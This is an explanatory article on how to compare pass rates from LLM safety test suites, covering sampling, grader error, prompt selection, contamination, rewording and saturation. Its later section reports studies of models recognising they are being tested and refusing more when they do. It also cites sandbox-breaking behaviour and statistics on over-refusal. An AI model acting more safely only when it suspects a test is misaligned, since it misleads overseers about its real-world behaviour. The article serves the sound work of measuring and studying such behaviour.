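# Comparing pass rates across LLM safety test suites and evaluation rounds

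## What a pass rate on a safety suite estimates

A safety suite is a set of prompts, with rules for running and grading them, used to measure how often a language model gives unsafe answers. Developers publish the results in system cards, the technical documents that accompany a new model, usually as one percentage per suite or per category of harm. Anthropic uses such results to decide whether a model is ready for release, which safeguards to ship with it and what to address in the next round of safety training (*Building strong safety evaluations*, 2026). Outsiders use the same percentages to compare a model with its predecessor or a competitor's model.

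### One round from start to finish

A round is one complete run of a suite on one version of a model. It starts with a set of prompts, such as 500 requests for help with fraud, weapons or stalking. The tester fixes the run settings, including the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message), the temperature (how random its word choice is) and whether the model reasons at length before answering. A script sends each prompt to the model and stores the reply. A grader then labels each reply safe or unsafe. The grader can be a person, a simple rule such as a search for refusal phrases, or a second language model with written instructions. For GPT-5, OpenAI had language models check each answer against the company's content policies. Finally, the tester divides the number of replies labeled safe by the total number of replies to get the pass rate.

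Suppose the older model fails 20 of the 500 prompts in round A, for a failure rate of 4.0% and a pass rate of 96.0%. The newer model fails 10 in round B, for a failure rate of 2.0% and a pass rate of 98.0%. Those ten fewer failures halve the failure rate but raise the pass rate by only two percentage points.

Developers draw conclusions from gaps of this size. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% of requests that broke its usage policy, against 97.27% for Claude Opus 4, and concluded that the newer model refuses such requests more reliably. Other conditions must hold before a reader can conclude from 20 and 10 failures that the model became safer.

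### Three claims in one sentence

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, address this question for attack success rates, which are failure rates on prompts written or altered to provoke unsafe answers. They start with a clinical trial in which 40% of patients on the standard treatment and 65% of those on a new treatment are alive after three years. The claim that 65% is more than 40% is descriptive, and nobody will dispute it. The claim that the new treatment would also keep more future patients alive is inferential, because it reaches beyond the people in the trial. The claim that the new treatment is better is evaluative, because it requires a judgement that three-year survival is the right measure, and a doctor might also consider side effects and cost.

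The running example involves the same three kinds of claim. The descriptive claim is that 4.0% is more than 2.0%. The inferential claim is that the two models' true failure rates differ, so that a fresh set of prompts of the same kind would show a gap too. The evaluative claim is that the newer model is safer, which could be false even if the inferential claim is true. A plain failure rate gives every failure the same weight, so the ten failures in round B could be usable weapons instructions and the twenty in round A mild insults. The suite could also run the bare model, while the public uses a product with filters around it. And behaviour under test may differ from behaviour in use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) relays Anthropic's finding that its two newest models voiced suspicion of being evaluated more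 often than any other recent Claude model, which the company thinks makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking of any such result what the researchers measured and which claims that supports, two questions from her graduate-school journal club. Chouldechova and colleagues turn much the same questions into two formal conditions, conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence requires the two true quantities behind the observed rates to be comparable. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another fails this condition, however many patients enrol. Measurement validity requires each observed rate to be a sound measurement of its true quantity.

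Both conditions in the paper mainly concern systematic measurement error, which, unlike chance variation, is not reduced by a larger sample. A comparison that uses the wrong grader on 50,000 prompts will have little random error but will still be wrong.

### The estimand

Statisticians call the true quantity behind an observed rate the estimand. The framework of Chouldechova and colleagues implies that a failure rate has no definite estimand until the tester has settled four things:

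- a population of prompts, *D*, from which the prompts in the suite are a sample;
- a definition of unsafe, *s*, which equals 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one;
- run conditions, *φ*, meaning the system prompt, temperature and other settings;
- a counting rule, which turns the labels on individual answers into a pass or a failure for the prompt.

If the model *L* answers each prompt once, the estimand is

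θ = Pr[ *s*(*L*(*x*; *φ*), *x*) = 1 ], with *x* drawn at random from *D*.

θ is the probability that the model gives an unsafe answer to a random prompt from the population under those conditions. Testers cannot observe θ directly, so they estimate it with the share of 500 prompts whose answers the grader labels unsafe. This estimate uses the 500 prompts in place of *D* and the grader's labels in place of *s*, so its validity depends on how well the prompts represent *D* and how accurately the labels reflect *s*.

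The choice of population alone can produce very different numbers for one model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports results on conversations chosen because OpenAI's existing models handled them badly, and warns that the error rates there do not represent average traffic. It also estimates, from a sample that resembles real traffic, that 99.9534% of the same model's outputs would comply with OpenAI's harassment policy. These results measure different things, so it is a mistake to compare one model's hard-prompt score with another model's traffic estimate. A tester may also treat the 500 prompts as the whole population, as with a fixed acceptance test. The pass rate then estimates only how the model would do if it answered those same prompts again.

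The conditions of a test run can change which model scores higher. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports harmless response rates for single requests under two set-ups. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% and the earlier Claude Opus 5 scored 96.34%. With the system prompts of the company's consumer website, Fable 5.1 scored 99.53% and Opus 5 scored 98.54%. These figures favour Opus 5 for a business that builds on the bare model and Fable 5.1 for a visitor to the website. The stated margins of error, at most 0.73 points, are too small to explain the reversal.

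The definition of unsafe needs the same care. Anthropic describes its grading in that evaluation as deliberately conservative. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose for a drug but then explained how to make the injection safer. Many answers of this sort counted as failures even though they actively discouraged drug use, and a developer with a looser definition would have reported a higher pass rate for the same answers. Even a precise definition can be a poor one. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a tester who defines an unsafe answer as one that contains the word "hibiscus". A grader could apply that rule almost without error, but the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety.

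### What can change between two rounds

The drop from 20 failures to 10 is evidence about the model only if nothing else changed. Any of the following could produce about the same drop without any improvement in the model.

| What changes | How 20 failures become about 10 |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The developer retires ten prompts that the old model failed and adds ten easy ones |
| Run settings | Round B includes a system prompt with safety instructions and round A does not |
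| Number of answers | Round A draws two answers per prompt and fails the prompt if either is unsafe; round B draws one |
| Counting rule | Both rounds draw five answers, but round A fails a prompt for one unsafe answer and round B only for three |
| Grader | The grader in round B misses half of the unsafe answers |

Chouldechova and colleagues found a case that closely resembles the row on the number of answers. It was a comparison of two attack methods in which one had 392 tries at each prompt and the other had one.

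Developers have reported grading problems in their own documents. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models, and one test of resistance to adversarial prompts showed an apparent gap between Anthropic's Claude 4 models and OpenAI's reasoning models. After reviewing a large selection of errors by hand, OpenAI (2025) judged that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader. In its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI traced a low score of 0.868 in the hate category to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. In both cases, the percentages were calculated correctly but would have misled a reader who took them as facts about the models.

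The model itself can also change while keeping the same name. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5.4 card that its figures for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from the figures at launch. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic attributes similar differences to routine updates of the evaluations. It is therefore safer to compare figures from the same card than to compare a new card's figure with one from an earlier card.

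### The vocabulary of chance

Even if nothing in the table changed and the grader makes no errors, pass rates can still differ by chance. *evalci (2026)*, which presents a software library for comparing evaluation results, describes a score as a noisy estimate of an underlying quantity. It points out that scores from two runs of the same model, at a temperature that allows random variation, can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Testers can check for this with a null test, like the one in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which compares two samples from the same model, so that any difference between them must be noise.

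The standard error measures that noise as the typical amount the failure rate would vary if the tester repeatedly drew 500 new prompts from the same population. For a rate *p* on *n* independent prompts, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 0.88 percentage points for round A and 0.63 for round B. The standard error is larger for rates near 50% and for short suites. For example, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates a standard error of about 4 points for a model that gets half of 164 questions right.

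A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions. The simplest version extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed rate, which here gives 2.3% to 5.7% for round A and 0.8% to 3.2% for round B. These intervals overlap, but we cannot tell from the overlap whether the rates differ, so we need the interval for the difference. The difference is 2.0 points with a standard error of 1.08, so its interval runs from about −0.1 to 4.1 points and just includes zero.

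The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two true rates were equal. For 20 failures against 10, it is about 0.06, slightly above the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the models are equally safe.

Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size when that difference is real. If a developer halved the true failure rate from 4% to 2%, a comparison of two independent sets of 500 prompts would give a significant result only about 46% of the time. Tests with low power can also miss regressions. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.5 card that for most categories the regressions were not statistically significant, but how reassuring that is depends on the size of regression the test could have detected.

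All of these figures are calculated as if the two rounds were separate samples. If both models answered the same 500 prompts, it is better to compare their results prompt by prompt, as Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

### Why the failure rate needs a companion

A program that replied "I can't help with that" to every message would be useless, yet it would record 0 failures in 500 and score better than both rounds. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, corresponds to a side effect in the clinical analogy, and a suite of harmful prompts cannot detect it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a typical trigger, "How to kill a python process", which is an ordinary programming question that contains an alarming verb.

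Testers therefore run a second set of prompts that look risky but are harmless, and count the refusals. *OR-Bench* (2024) contains 80,000 such prompts, plus 600 toxic ones to check that models still refuse those. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic, for example a request for a plan to repeat a crime with a request for a historical account of it. The harmless prompts can distinguish models with similar risk scores. Among an older generation of models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an average risk score of 12.96 and OpenAI's o3 had 16.01 (lower is better), with overlapping margins of error, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 21.07% of the harmless prompts and o3 refused 7.42%. DeepSeek R1 refused only 0.49% of them but had a risk score of 74.39.

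A model's over-refusal rate and its compliance rate on harmful prompts have to be measured separately, even though the figures above suggest a simple trade between caution and helpfulness. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 models, found over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70% and a correlation of −0.03 between over-refusal and compliance on harmful prompts. Airavata, the model with the highest over-refusal rate, still complied with 11.70% of harmful requests. With only 21 models, a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible, so the audit does not prove that the two rates are unrelated.

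The trade-off between helping with legitimate requests and refusing malicious ones can be clear among a single developer's models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in agentic coding and computer-use tests, the model helped with benign and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate of the models compared and refused malicious requests at the lowest rate. In the running example, if the newer model also refused 45 of 500 harmless prompts where the older one had refused 10, its ten fewer failures could reflect a general reluctance to answer rather than a better ability to recognize dangerous requests.

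Counting refusals also has limits. *OR-Bench* calls refusal a false binary, since a model can decline the harmful part of a request and help with the rest. In some conversations, refusing is the unsafe answer. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes Anthropic's view that a model fails if it simply declines to engage with a user in crisis. The over-refusal rate also has an estimand, which depends on the population of harmless prompts and the definition of refusal. In *Fortress*, a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, classifies answers as refusals or non-refusals.

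## How the choice of prompts moves the failure rate

A failure rate describes only the population its prompts come from. The same model can fail one in five prompts obtained one way and fewer than one in a thousand obtained another way.

### Where prompts come from

Many testers take a policy's list of forbidden uses, such as fraud or harassment, and write a few requests for each. The resulting rate describes the requests they thought of, in the proportions they chose. They didn't sample these requests from a larger collection, so it isn't clear what population a confidence interval around the rate would describe.

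A developer can instead sample its users' conversations before a release, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI do in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They pick random user messages from recent ChatGPT traffic, keep each conversation up to that message and have the unreleased model write the next reply, which a grader labels. The sample comes from a real population, but it leaves out ChatGPT Enterprise customers, developers who build on OpenAI's models, conversations with attached files and anyone who has not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

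Outsiders don't have access to recent private traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people held with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models each rewrite the final reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting estimates differed from the rates after release by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private traffic. They correctly indicated which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but a poor basis for ranking similar models.

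Testers also keep prompts on which earlier models did badly. OpenAI chose the more than 600 prompts in the GPT-5.4 card's bias test because GPT-4o-mini often gave biased answers to them. A rate on such prompts measures how a model does on an older model's weak spots.

Finally, a language model can write or reword the prompts. For one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacker models wrote adversarial prompts under instructions to get past the safety training of earlier GPT models. The population is all the prompts those attackers would produce under those instructions, so a different attacker would produce a different population.

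### Hard prompts and ordinary traffic

The GPT-5.4 card covers both hard prompts, which OpenAI calls Production Benchmarks, and representative traffic. For the traffic estimate, OpenAI took users' conversations with GPT-5.2 and had GPT-5.4 write new replies. Of these replies, 99.9534% complied with the harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000.

On the hard harassment prompts, GPT-5.4 failed 21.0% of the time. After release, Williams and colleagues measured 63.4 harassment violations per 100,000 replies in real traffic, so the failure rate on the hard prompts was about 330 times the rate in use.

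Hard prompts are still needed because ordinary traffic contains so few failures. At 47 harassment violations per 100,000 replies, a sample of 500 ordinary conversations would contain none about 79% of the time, so a tester could not detect the rate halving. The same number of hard prompts would give about 105 failures. But a change in the failure rate on hard prompts is only useful for forecasting if the rate in ordinary traffic moves in the same direction.

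Williams and colleagues tested how well hard prompts and regenerated traffic predict changes in the real violation rate, using nine categories of disallowed content and three model releases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Regenerated traffic predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and the hard prompts predicted it in 7. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, for example, violent wrongdoing fell from 24.9 to 15.9 violations per 100,000 replies in real use but rose from 2.1% to 2.9% on the hard prompts.

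The contrast is weaker than 7 against 12 suggests. Three of the six misses are in extremism, where no model failed any hard prompt, so the suite could not show a change in either direction. Excluding extremism, the counts are 7 of 10 and 9 of 10. OpenAI's researchers were also testing their own method, and they used the same graders for the forecast and the real traffic, so a grading error common to both would not have shown up.

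The violent wrongdoing figures also show why testers cannot use a fixed factor to convert a hard-prompt rate into a traffic rate. The hard-prompt rate was about 84 times the traffic rate for GPT-5.2 and about 182 times for GPT-5.4. Yet OpenAI uses a fixed factor for its bias test. It chose prompts roughly ten times as hard as ordinary traffic and divides the score by 10 to estimate bias in normal use, which assumes that the prompts are ten times as hard for every model.

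Representative samples can mislead too, since traffic changes while the model stays the same. In Williams and colleagues' data, the typical category's weekly rate varied more under a single model than it changed from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. A tester who compares one model on December's conversations with another on March's has changed the prompts as well as the model. Having both models respond to the same conversations is safer.

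### Selecting prompts that failed before

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of failing each of 1,000 prompts, and a tester runs it once on each. The model fails about 100. The tester keeps only those 100 as a new suite, meant to be harder, on which the model's recorded failure rate is 100%. If the tester runs the same model on the new suite, it fails only about 10 prompts, because its chance of failing each one is still 10%. The recorded failure rate falls from 100% to 10% even though the model has not changed.

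Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Cases picked for an extreme result tend to give a less extreme one the next time, because the first result was partly luck.

Real prompts differ in difficulty, which makes the effect smaller. Write *p* for the per-prompt failure probability, the chance that the model fails a given prompt when it answers once. A prompt enters the new suite with probability *p* and then fails again with probability *p*, so the expected failure rate on the second run is

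E[*p*²] / E[*p*],

where E is the average over the original prompts. If *p* is 0.1 for every prompt, this is 0.01/0.1, or 10%. Now suppose that 900 prompts have a 5% chance of failure and 100 have a 55% chance, which leaves the overall rate at 10%. About 45 of the easier prompts and 55 of the harder ones enter the new suite, and 32 or 33 of those 100 fail again. If 100 prompts always fail and the other 900 never do, all 100 fail again and there is no false improvement.

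The size of the false improvement depends on how much the answers vary from run to run. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, sent 370 harmful requests to each of two models five times at temperature 0. The wording of the answers often changed, but the safety label never did. A suite built from past failures would show almost no false improvement under those settings. It would show more at the higher temperatures that real products use. Random grading mistakes would increase it further, because a mistake that put a prompt in the suite may not happen again.

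Ignoring the run that selected the prompts and running the old model again alongside the new one removes the effect of luck, but the suite still consists of prompts that are hard for the old model in particular. Suppose models A and B each fail 100 of 1,000 prompts every time, and only 20 prompts are on both lists. On a suite of A's failures, A fails 100% and B fails 20%, although both fail 10% of the full 1,000. A suite of B's failures would reverse the result.

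In the Astra card, OpenAI describes the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol as expected, because attackers wrote the fixed set of adversarial prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. Some of Astra's lead on that set may therefore come from the choice of prompts, and the scores alone cannot show how much. The card also includes a test that is fairer to the older models, in which attackers talk to each model over several turns and adjust to its answers.

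### The mix of categories

A suite's total failure rate also depends on the share of prompts in each category. Suppose a model fails 1% of fraud prompts and 10% of harassment prompts. If 80% of the suite is about fraud and the rest is about harassment, it fails 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8% overall. If the developer then changes the suite to equal numbers of each, the total becomes 5.5%. On 500 prompts, the same model would fail 14 before the change and 27 or 28 after it.

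A change in the mix of prompts can also hide an improvement. Suppose a new model fails 0.8% of fraud prompts and 8% of harassment prompts, both a fifth lower than the old model's rates. Its overall failure rate on the 50/50 suite is 4.4%, which looks worse than the old model's 2.8% on the 80/20 suite.

No mix of prompts is right for every purpose. Zhou and colleagues used 100 requests each for physical harm, cyber abuse and fraud, and 70 for violent wrongdoing, which gives the first three categories equal weight however often people ask about them. Weighting by traffic can hide rare but severe failures. Williams and colleagues found 110.2 disallowed sexual replies per 100,000 in GPT-5.4's traffic, but 3.7 that gave unsafe help with self-harm or suicide. If the self-harm failures doubled, the total failure rate would barely change, even though each one could lead to a death. Either choice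 is defensible if both rounds use the same mix, or if the developer publishes the results by category so that readers can reweight them.

### Prompts that do not test the policy

Some prompts do not belong in a safety suite. Chouldechova and colleagues examined content validity, the degree to which a test's items match what the test is supposed to cover, in a set of 160 prompts. Chu and colleagues had written these prompts for an earlier comparison of attack methods, with ten for each of 16 categories from the usage policies of large AI providers.

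Even without any attack, failure rates on these prompts had ranged from 31% for Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% for Vicuna 7B, and had reached 80% to 94% in some categories. The rates may have been this high because some prompts could be answered without clearly violating the providers' policies. One prompt in the adult content category asked how adult content creators manage their online presence, which a model can answer without breaking any reasonable reading of those policies. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten prompts in the political category would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and clearly be allowed in two.

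If the grader counts every helpful answer as a failure, a model that follows the policy perfectly could fail two of the ten prompts. If the model also gives the user the benefit of the doubt in the borderline cases, it fails nine. Chu and colleagues reported attack success above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and treated it as a breach of an explicit prohibition, but these prompts cannot support that conclusion.

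The classification is one team's judgement of ten prompts, and another team might sort the seven borderline ones differently. This possible disagreement strengthens the case for having people who know the policy check each prompt before the first round. Harmless prompts add more failures to the scores of models that are more willing to answer legitimate questions.

### Rewording the same request

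Most suites use one wording of each request, though users could phrase it in many ways. The text around the request also matters. Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, tested seven open models of up to eight billion parameters on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. They switched three elements of the prompt on and off: a system prompt with instructions to be cautious and harmless, an instruction about how to begin the answer, and an alteration meant to provoke an unsafe answer. A grader model scored each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful), and scores of 3 or more counted as unsafe. The researchers then compared the scores under two versions of the prompt with a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than those in another.

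In one comparison they varied only the cautious system prompt and kept the other two elements switched on. Llama 3 failed 1.53% of the requests with the system prompt and 6.53% without it, or 8 and 34 of the 520. Llama 2 failed 22.11% with it and 31.15% without it, and one Mistral model failed 8.26% and 16.53%. The system prompt made no significant difference to two other models. A version of Zephyr did slightly worse with it, failing 96.15% against 92.88%. (The seventh model lacked data for this comparison.)

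So a report that two rounds used "the same 520 prompts" omits something that can quadruple the failure rate. But the models are small and old, and the Mann-Whitney test treats the two sets of answers as independent samples even though they respond to the same requests.

Zhou and colleagues varied the request and kept the system prompt fixed. They prepared five versions of each of 370 harmful requests: the original, a paraphrase made by translating the request into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Five models, all now several generations old, answered every version at temperature 0. A Claude model graded the answers, and its labels agreed well with a human's on a sample of 185.

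| Model | Failure rate, original wording | Range over the five wordings | Failed in at least one wording | Safe in the original but unsafe in another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 7.3–13.5% | 16.8% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 4.3–7.0% | 12.4% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 10.8–15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 6.5–14.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 6.8–20.0% | 25.1% | 6.2% |

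No single type of rewording caused the most failures in every model. Of 20 comparisons between the original and a reworded version, six showed a statistically significant difference, and most of those showed fewer failures after rewording. Different requests failed in different wordings, which is why Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 27.8% of the requests in at least one version but no more than 14.9% in any single version. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because repeating the original wording produced no new failures in the two models the researchers checked.

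The choice of wording also affects which model looks safer. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest failure rate of the five models in the original wording, at 18.9%, and the second lowest when the requests were indirect questions, at 6.8%. Some of that drop occurred because rewording had turned some requests into abstract questions that a model could safely answer. The grader judged that only 82.4% of the indirect versions kept the harmful intent of the original, against more than 90% for the other types. Anyone who rewords a suite therefore needs to check that each prompt still asks for the same thing.

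The column for failures in at least one wording uses a stricter counting rule than the other columns. Adding wordings can raise this rate but never lower it, so it should not be compared with another suite's single-wording rate. Five wordings of a prompt also don't count as five independent prompts, because their outcomes tend to be correlated. Rewording affects over-refusal too. Among 250 harmless prompts, between 6% and 18% were answered in the original wording but refused in at least one other.

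### Prompts the model has trained on

A developer may have trained its model on the suite's prompts or on similar ones, which researchers call contamination. The GPT-5.4 card reports two tests of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a tool's output to make the model disobey its user. OpenAI states that both tests are splits, or portions, of the data it used for training and so do not show how well the model handles new attacks. The test prompts share the sources and style of the training prompts.

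In the running example, suppose 250 of the 500 prompts come from a collection the developer later used for training, and each half of the suite accounts for 10 of the 20 failures in round A. If training removes every failure on those 250 prompts and changes nothing else, there are 10 failures in round B. The overall failure rate drops from 4.0% to 2.0%, but the rate on the prompts not used for training is still 4.0%.

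A developer can look for this by including prompts from a source it kept out of training. OpenAI did so for its fixed set of adversarial prompts in the Astra card, where half the prompts in each evaluation came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. If the two halves are equally difficult and a model does much better on the familiar one, its robustness depends partly on familiarity. Readers can see this only if the developer reports the two halves separately.

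Keeping a suite private stops its prompts from spreading across the web and into training data. But developers can still train on similar prompts of their own, and outsiders cannot check the suite's content. Chouldechova and colleagues could find the harmless "political" prompts only because Chu and colleagues had published them.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave more cautiously because it recognizes that it is being tested, and keeping a test suite private does little to prevent this. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read conversations and classify each as real use or an evaluation. It labeled 5.38% of real conversations as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the conversations in each group of tests. For the two private suites, the rates were 98.89% and 99.51%. Both of those suites measure capability, but the model identified tests of scheming and of cheating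 on tasks just as easily. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, and noticing one may not change its answer. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognizing a test, mentioning it in the written reasoning, and acting on it. Mentions are the easiest to count, but counting them misses any recognition the model doesn't write down. In the OpenAI experiment, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 26.80% of the scheming tests and 0.018% of real conversations.

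Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, measured how refusals relate to mentions of being tested in a model's reasoning. They drew 500 answers from the open model Qwen3-32B to each of 55 adversarial prompts from *Fortress*, and used a grader model to sort the answers by the kind of test mentioned, if any. The refusal rate was 34.7% when the reasoning mentioned no test, 42.6% when it described the user as testing the model's abilities, and 79.8% when it described the user as testing the model's safety. Across all answers that mentioned a test, the refusal rate was about 62%.

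The refusal rate over all the answers was 44.7%. If recognizing the test caused the whole difference, it raised the refusal rate by 10 points, from 34.7%. The increase would probably be smaller in a typical suite, because the researchers chose the 55 prompts that made the model mention tests most often. Recognition may also not be the cause, since a blatantly harmful prompt could both look like a test and provoke a refusal.

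To check for causation, Zhuang and Aranguri added sentences about being tested to model reasoning that had none. Ten of the eleven added sentences shifted the model's behaviour in the direction the researchers say they predicted. However, they report in their results that sentences about safety tests increased compliance, but write in their discussion that these sentences led to more refusals than sentences about ability tests. Until someone resolves that contradiction, the experiment gives only weak support for a causal link in either direction.

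OpenAI also writes that models' recognition of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* cites work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that newer open models more often mention being tested and that this inflates their measured safety. In comparisons between rounds, such a trend could make each new model look safer than the last.

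Suppose two models both fail 5% of the prompts they do not recognize as tests and 1% of those they do. The older model recognizes a quarter of the prompts as tests, so its failure rate is 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 1% = 4.0%. The newer one recognizes three quarters, so its rate is 2.0%. These are the rates of rounds A and B, yet both models would fail 5% of the same requests from real users if they did not mistake them for tests.

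Regenerated traffic largely avoids the problem of models recognizing tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of regenerated conversations as evaluations, close to the 5.38% for real ones. But a sample of traffic may not include the rarest and most dangerous requests. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to turn up among one million, so testers still have to write prompts for such cases, and a model may recognize those prompts as a test.

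## Suite difficulty and scores near the ceiling

Even with a fixed set of prompts, the failure rate is only an average. A model can have the same failure rate on two suites, and those rates can then change very differently as the model improves.

### Difficulty as a distribution

Each prompt has its own per-prompt failure probability for a given model, so a suite's difficulty is the whole distribution of those probabilities. At least three kinds of suite would produce about 20 failures in 500 prompts:

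- a uniform suite, where every prompt has a 4% chance of failure;
- a mixed suite, where 40 prompts have a 50% chance and the other 460 almost never fail;
- a split suite, where 20 prompts fail almost every time and the other 480 almost never do.

The model is slightly unreliable on every prompt in the uniform suite, while its failures in the split suite are confined to those 20 requests, and any user who sends one will get an unsafe answer. Testers can't distinguish the two suites from one run, because it gives only a single pass or failure for each prompt. They need either repeated answers from one model or answers from many models.

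### The item response model

Psychometricians, who study tests for people, use item response theory to separate a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of the questions. For a safety suite, write *m* for the model's safety and *b* for the prompt's difficulty. The simplest version of the theory is

P(pass) = logistic(*m* − *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*m* − *b*)).

A model whose safety *m* equals the prompt's difficulty *b* passes half the time. The gap *m* − *b*, measured in logits, is the natural logarithm of the odds of passing (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing). An improvement of one logit multiplies the odds by *e*, or about 2.72.

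Suppose a model passes 99.0% of the prompts on an easy suite where all prompts are equally difficult, so its odds of passing each one are 99 to 1. If it improves by one logit, the odds rise to 269 to 1 and the pass rate to 99.6%. On a hard suite where the model passes 50%, the same improvement raises the odds from even to 2.72 to 1 and the pass rate to 73%. If each suite has 500 prompts, the model would fail about 3 fewer on the easy suite and about 116 fewer on the hard one.

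The shape of the distribution also affects how much the failure count falls. A one-logit improvement reduces the 20 failures to 7 or 8 on the uniform suite and to about 11 on the mixed suite. The split suite still has about 20, because a prompt that fails 99.9% of the time would still fail 99.7% of the time after the improvement.

A common extension adds a slope *a*, called discrimination, which makes the chance of passing logistic(*a*(*m* − *b*)). With a slope of 1, a model half a unit below a prompt's difficulty passes 38% of the time, and a model half a unit above it passes 62% of the time. A slope of 3 separates the two models much better, with pass rates of 18% and 82%.

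A prompt gives the most information about a model's safety when the prompt's difficulty is close to the model's level of safety. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), by Hofmann and colleagues, explains this principle for tests of ability. The standard measure of this information is Fisher information, *a*²*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's chance of passing and *a* is the slope, or how sharply that chance rises with the model's safety. With a slope of 1, it is 0.25 for a prompt that the model passes half the time and 0.0099 for one that it passes 99% of the time. So 500 of the easier prompts estimate the model's safety about as precisely as 20 of the harder ones.

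### Percentage points, ratios and odds ratios

| Change in failure rate | Drop in percentage points | Ratio of failure rates | Odds ratio for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, 4.0% to 2.0% | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Easy suite, 1.0% to 0.37% | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Hard suite, 50% to 26.9% | 23.1 | 0.54 | 0.37 |

Percentage points answer the question of how many failures the change prevents. If users sent a million requests like those in the running example, a drop of 2.0 points would mean 20,000 fewer unsafe answers. The ratio of failure rates gives the share of failures that remains, here half. (The ratio of pass rates, 98/96 or 1.02, makes the same change look trivial.)

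The odds ratio measures how far the model moved on the logit scale, so it is 0.37 on both the easy and hard suites. This match depends on the item response model being right and on the prompts within each suite being about equally difficult. On the mixed suite, a one-logit improvement multiplies the odds of failure on each prompt by 0.37, but the overall odds ratio is 0.53.

Near the ceiling, whether two models look similar can depend on whether you compare pass rates or failure rates. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), gpt-5-thinking scored 0.995 on adversarial prompts about non-violent crime and the older o3 scored 0.985. OpenAI described the two models as generally on par, which is fair for a gap of one percentage point, but o3 failed three times as often. On violence, the scores were 0.999 and 0.992, so o3 failed about eight times as often, though rounding alone could put that factor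 anywhere from 5 to 17.

### Suites that no longer separate models

A test suite is saturated when current models score so close to 100% that it no longer separates them. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that its standard set of requests for disallowed content was saturated and no longer gave a useful signal of incremental changes. It planned to stop publishing the set and moved to harder conversations. It found statistically significant changes on these between GPT-4o and its successor, gpt-5-main, including improvements on illicit advice and a regression on threatening hate.

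Anthropic's scores on single harmful requests reached the ceiling a few months later. When Claude Opus 4.5 scored 99.78% in November 2025, the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, called the evaluation saturated. The later scores are lower:

| Card | Model | Harmless response rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 98.76% | English only |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.78% | Before Anthropic added Hindi and explosives |
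| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.64% | Seven languages, 15 topics |
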